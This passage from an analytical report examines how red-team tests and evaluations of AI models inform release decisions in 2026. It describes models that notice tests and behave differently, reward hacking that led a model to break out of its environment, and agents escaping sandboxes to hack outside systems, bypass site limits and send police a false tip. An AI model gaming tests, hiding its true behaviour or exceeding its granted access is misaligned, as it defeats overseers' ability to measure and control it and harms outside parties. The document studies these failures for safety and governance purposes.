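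Defences that stop nearly all the attacks on a fixed list usually do much worse against attackers who adapt. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) likewise found that adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures.

### Models that notice tests

All of these methods assume that a model responds to a given message in the same way whoever sends it. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the test does not measure how it behaves in use.

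Suppose the bank's assistant can look up customers' files and would misuse this access in 1% of real tasks, but it recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. The testers will measure a rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Extrapolating from the riskiest queries wouldn't help either, because the scores come from the same tests.

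Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, because models now notice tests more often and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The AI Security Institute had used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests. It found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

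The count of "a few" out of 2,700 may be too low, because the monitor could only check what the models wrote down. The institute's methods for detecting deliberate underperformance also became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model doing a more complex task. So there is good evidence that some models detect tests, but much weaker evidence about how much this lowers measured failure rates. An assessor can correct for a judge's errors by checking a sample of its decisions, but before release she has no sample of real use with which to correct the test results in the same way.

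Tests built from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small trial release, mainly so that the test queries resemble later ones. This works better for a chat assistant than for a new kind of agent that nobody has used yet.

### Checking a forecast after release

Once people are using the system, the developer can check the forecast against live queries. Jones and colleagues propose measuring elicitation probabilities on these queries and tracking how the highest ones grow. If those probabilities rise faster than predicted, the developer can correct the forecast before a serious failure occurs. Live queries also include kinds of request that the test missed.

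The bank can also count actual failures, but rare ones are hard to find. Suppose the forecast is one leak in 100,000 conversations and the assistant has a million conversations a month, so the bank expects ten leaks a month. If staff read 1,000 conversations chosen at random, they will very likely find no leaks, even if the true rate is ten times the forecast.

A judge can narrow the search for leaks if it raises few false alarms. If a million conversations contain ten leaks, as forecast, a judge with a 0.1% false alarm rate and a 90% catch rate would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine leaks, which staff could read in a few days. Anything from 4 to 15 confirmed leaks would fit the forecast, and 40 would show that the forecast was too low. A judge with a 30% false alarm rate would flag about 300,000 conversations, too many for staff to read.

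The bank could check for test-awareness by comparing the confirmed failure rate in live use with the failure rate on the same kinds of request in tests. A higher live rate would be a warning sign, although it could also mean that the test requests were too easy.

For attacks, the most useful records are how many accounts tried to get past the safeguards, how long each kept trying and what share succeeded. A forecast based on red-team hours could be checked against these records, and the success rate would fill the gap in SaferAI's cyber models. The date a working method first appears on a public forum also matters, because attackers can then copy the method without spending the hours needed to find it.

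Successful attacks are the hardest events to count. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty disguised their questions as harmless ones, and a thief who did that well would look like any other customer in the bank's logs. Having no recorded attacks is therefore much weaker evidence for a forecast than having no recorded interest rate errors, which customers will eventually complain about.

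## Whether test findings change risk assessments and release decisions

Suppose a red team gets a bank's chat assistant to reveal another customer's balance three days before launch. If the bank launches the assistant unchanged, the test has not protected any customers. Defenders of AI developers' safety frameworks think findings like this delay launches and change products. Critics think companies mostly decide on a release for commercial reasons and then cite the tests that support the decision.

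To tell whether a test finding changed a particular release decision, an outsider would need to know what the company would have done if the test had gone the other way. She can't observe that, so she has to rely on indirect evidence. A finding is more likely to have mattered if the company had committed beforehand to act on such a result, and if acting on it was expensive.

### What developers commit to in writing

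*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers score each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% and weight it by how important they think it is. The four groups count equally. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, with 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

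None of the twelve frameworks commits its developer to using red-team findings to update its risk models, and all scored 10% or less on this criterion. None publishes severity and probability scores for ranking the risks it identifies. A bank with such a framework could test its assistant thoroughly, leave every entry in its risk register unchanged and still comply with the framework. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer will accept, so developers have no stated limit to compare even a clear finding against.

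The study comes from SaferAI, which also produced the numerical models of cyberattacks, and its criteria favour that kind of modelling. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write the framework of G42, the developer that came third with 24%. The ranking also depends on what assessors count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but a rival scorecard that covers more than the frameworks gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

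A review of documents scores what companies publish, not what they do, so a careless developer with good writers can score higher than a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report of test results it had promised in its framework. The scores are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that they assessed, and OpenAI has added a second framework under which it estimates the probability and severity of most of its risks.

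### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for this leap in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

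An outside review is useful here because a developer can gain publicity by calling its own model too dangerous to sell. Epoch AI's review makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger, but it can't show how much the danger influenced the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company could apparently have put the model on general sale without crossing any of its own thresholds. It seems to have acted on the test finding anyway. This is good evidence that tests can influence a release, but weaker evidence that the frameworks do.

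The restriction kept models of this class off the market only briefly. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The finding therefore affected when the public got such a model and what safeguards came with it.

On 7 April, Anthropic also published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos Preview. Three days later, it amended the text to clarify that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. This matters to anyone relying on the assessment because an attacker might get past the parts nobody tested.

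Findings had already changed smaller decisions about the same model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February after it noticed the model learning to win rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks. A company loses much less by discarding three days of training than by withholding a finished model, so these decisions are weaker evidence that it will act on test findings.

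Even so, some findings had no effect. Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. To find out what such tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several commercially available models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Nobody knows how much harm came from dismissing the warnings, but the experiment shows that ignoring many of them could be dangerous.

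### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI's decision in August 2026 had two causes. In July, it disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over five days an AI agent broke into several outside computers and then into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

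According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, put its largest planned run on hold, and expanded its monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

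OpenAI made these decisions itself. It voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra had partly separate effects. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. After the finding, it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules. These later changes can be traced to an assessment of the model's ability, but OpenAI attributes the pause in training to both developments, so the pause can't be traced to the assessment alone.

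This is the defenders' best example. OpenAI had set the threshold before it tested Astra, it acted because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold, and the delay was expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety.

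Critics can reply that OpenAI also decides when the danger has passed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for resuming its largest run, and that it considers the framework, written largely in December 2023, out of date and is rewriting it. A company that rewrites a rule just as it starts to matter may be trying to escape it. Stelling and colleagues describe a more suspicious case at xAI. A draft of the company's framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after the model's release, had no such thresholds.

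OpenAI, by contrast, added requirements, and in September it published its guidelines for writing safety cases before continuing a training run. The public could use GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the August decision seems to have delayed the model without stopping it.

Anthropic had similar incidents but announced a different conclusion. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Yet Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. The two companies' actions were more similar than their announcements, and Axios points out that neither was stopping development.

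### When the test is the hazard

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six runs, which made up three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other, and an environment that should have been sealed was connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic was able to contact had noticed anything.

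Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before this, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterwards. If staff had read 1,000 of these runs chosen at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the environment (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and reported that the model took unauthorised actions online.

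In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

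An ordinary test can cause trouble. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. No attacker was involved, and the task needed no hacking skill. If a company picks enough web pages at random, some will have forms whose submissions matter to somebody.

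The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no separate category for testing as a hazard, though OpenAI's loss-of-control category could cover a model that breaks out of a test. Stelling and colleagues had found a related gap before these incidents, when all twelve developers scored 10% or less on having a process to look for unlisted kinds of risk.

Anthropic acknowledges that a test range with only fictional companies may look low-risk, and that developers have to change how they model such threats. It had spent the spring improving its security, but that work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

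The design of capability tests increases this hazard. Testers remove safeguards that would block an attack, give the model a task that rewards persistence and repeat the test thousands of times. The tests happen before the release decision, so a developer that assesses only the risk of releasing a model does not account for the hazard.

These findings changed practice. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment by default, check the seal before each evaluation and have a monitor watch every run. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The drawback is less realism, because a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test.

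Anthropic's view of the incidents also changed. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. By the end of August, it attributed them to both. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, and unlikely to arise in ordinary use. Further testing led the company to publish a less favourable assessment of its own model.

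### The findings nobody publishes

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to describe these cases, and companies have less reason to publish a worrying result they ignored than one they acted on. Suppose a developer has 40 worrying findings in a year, and eight of them change a release. If it publishes those eight and only two of the other 32, outsiders will see findings change a release in eight cases out of ten, when the true share is one in five.

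Unreported repairs distort the record in the other direction, by making test findings seem less influential than they were. If engineers fixed 15 of the 32 remaining problems before release without reporting it, findings changed the product in 23 of 40 cases. Anthropic discarded the three days of training in February but described this publicly only at the end of August, in a post on its security work. Most such repairs probably never appear in a public post.

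The published cases show that findings can change decisions, even expensive ones, but not how often this happens. Ordinary disclosures don't show this either, since Kaur's review of nine found that most results lacked even basic counts. A developer could make the record much more informative by stating before each test what result would delay the release, then publishing the result and the decision together.

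### Who can check the developers

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but within weeks the government forced a company to withdraw models it had already released.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary with concerns that people could get around the safeguards of Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The next day, 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models. The company restored them on 1 July. Officials say Anthropic knew of the danger and failed to honour the order, while Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

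OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes a case in which a concern about safeguards clearly changed a release before anyone had found harm. It classifies the case as a hazard rather than an incident for that reason. But the concern reached the government through a phone call from another company's chief executive, and the government's power to act came from export law. Other developers couldn't learn from this case what test result would get their own models withdrawn.

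Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's approach as a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders can't assess the government's reasoning any better than they can assess a company's, even if the government is checking models carefully.

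Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings but can't delay a release. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, the chair of a parliamentary science committee wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, safety evidence before release, powers to restrict or halt deployment, and independent verification of safety claims. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept.

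These proposals fit the 2026 cases well. Mandatory reporting would reduce the selection problem, at least for incidents that developers notice. Independent verification would let someone compare a finding with the decision that followed. But the proposals are not law, and most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

The companies are meanwhile arranging some checks themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these three, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the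 end of January.

An auditor with access to the unpublished findings and the dates of the decisions that followed could count how often a finding changed a release. However, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.
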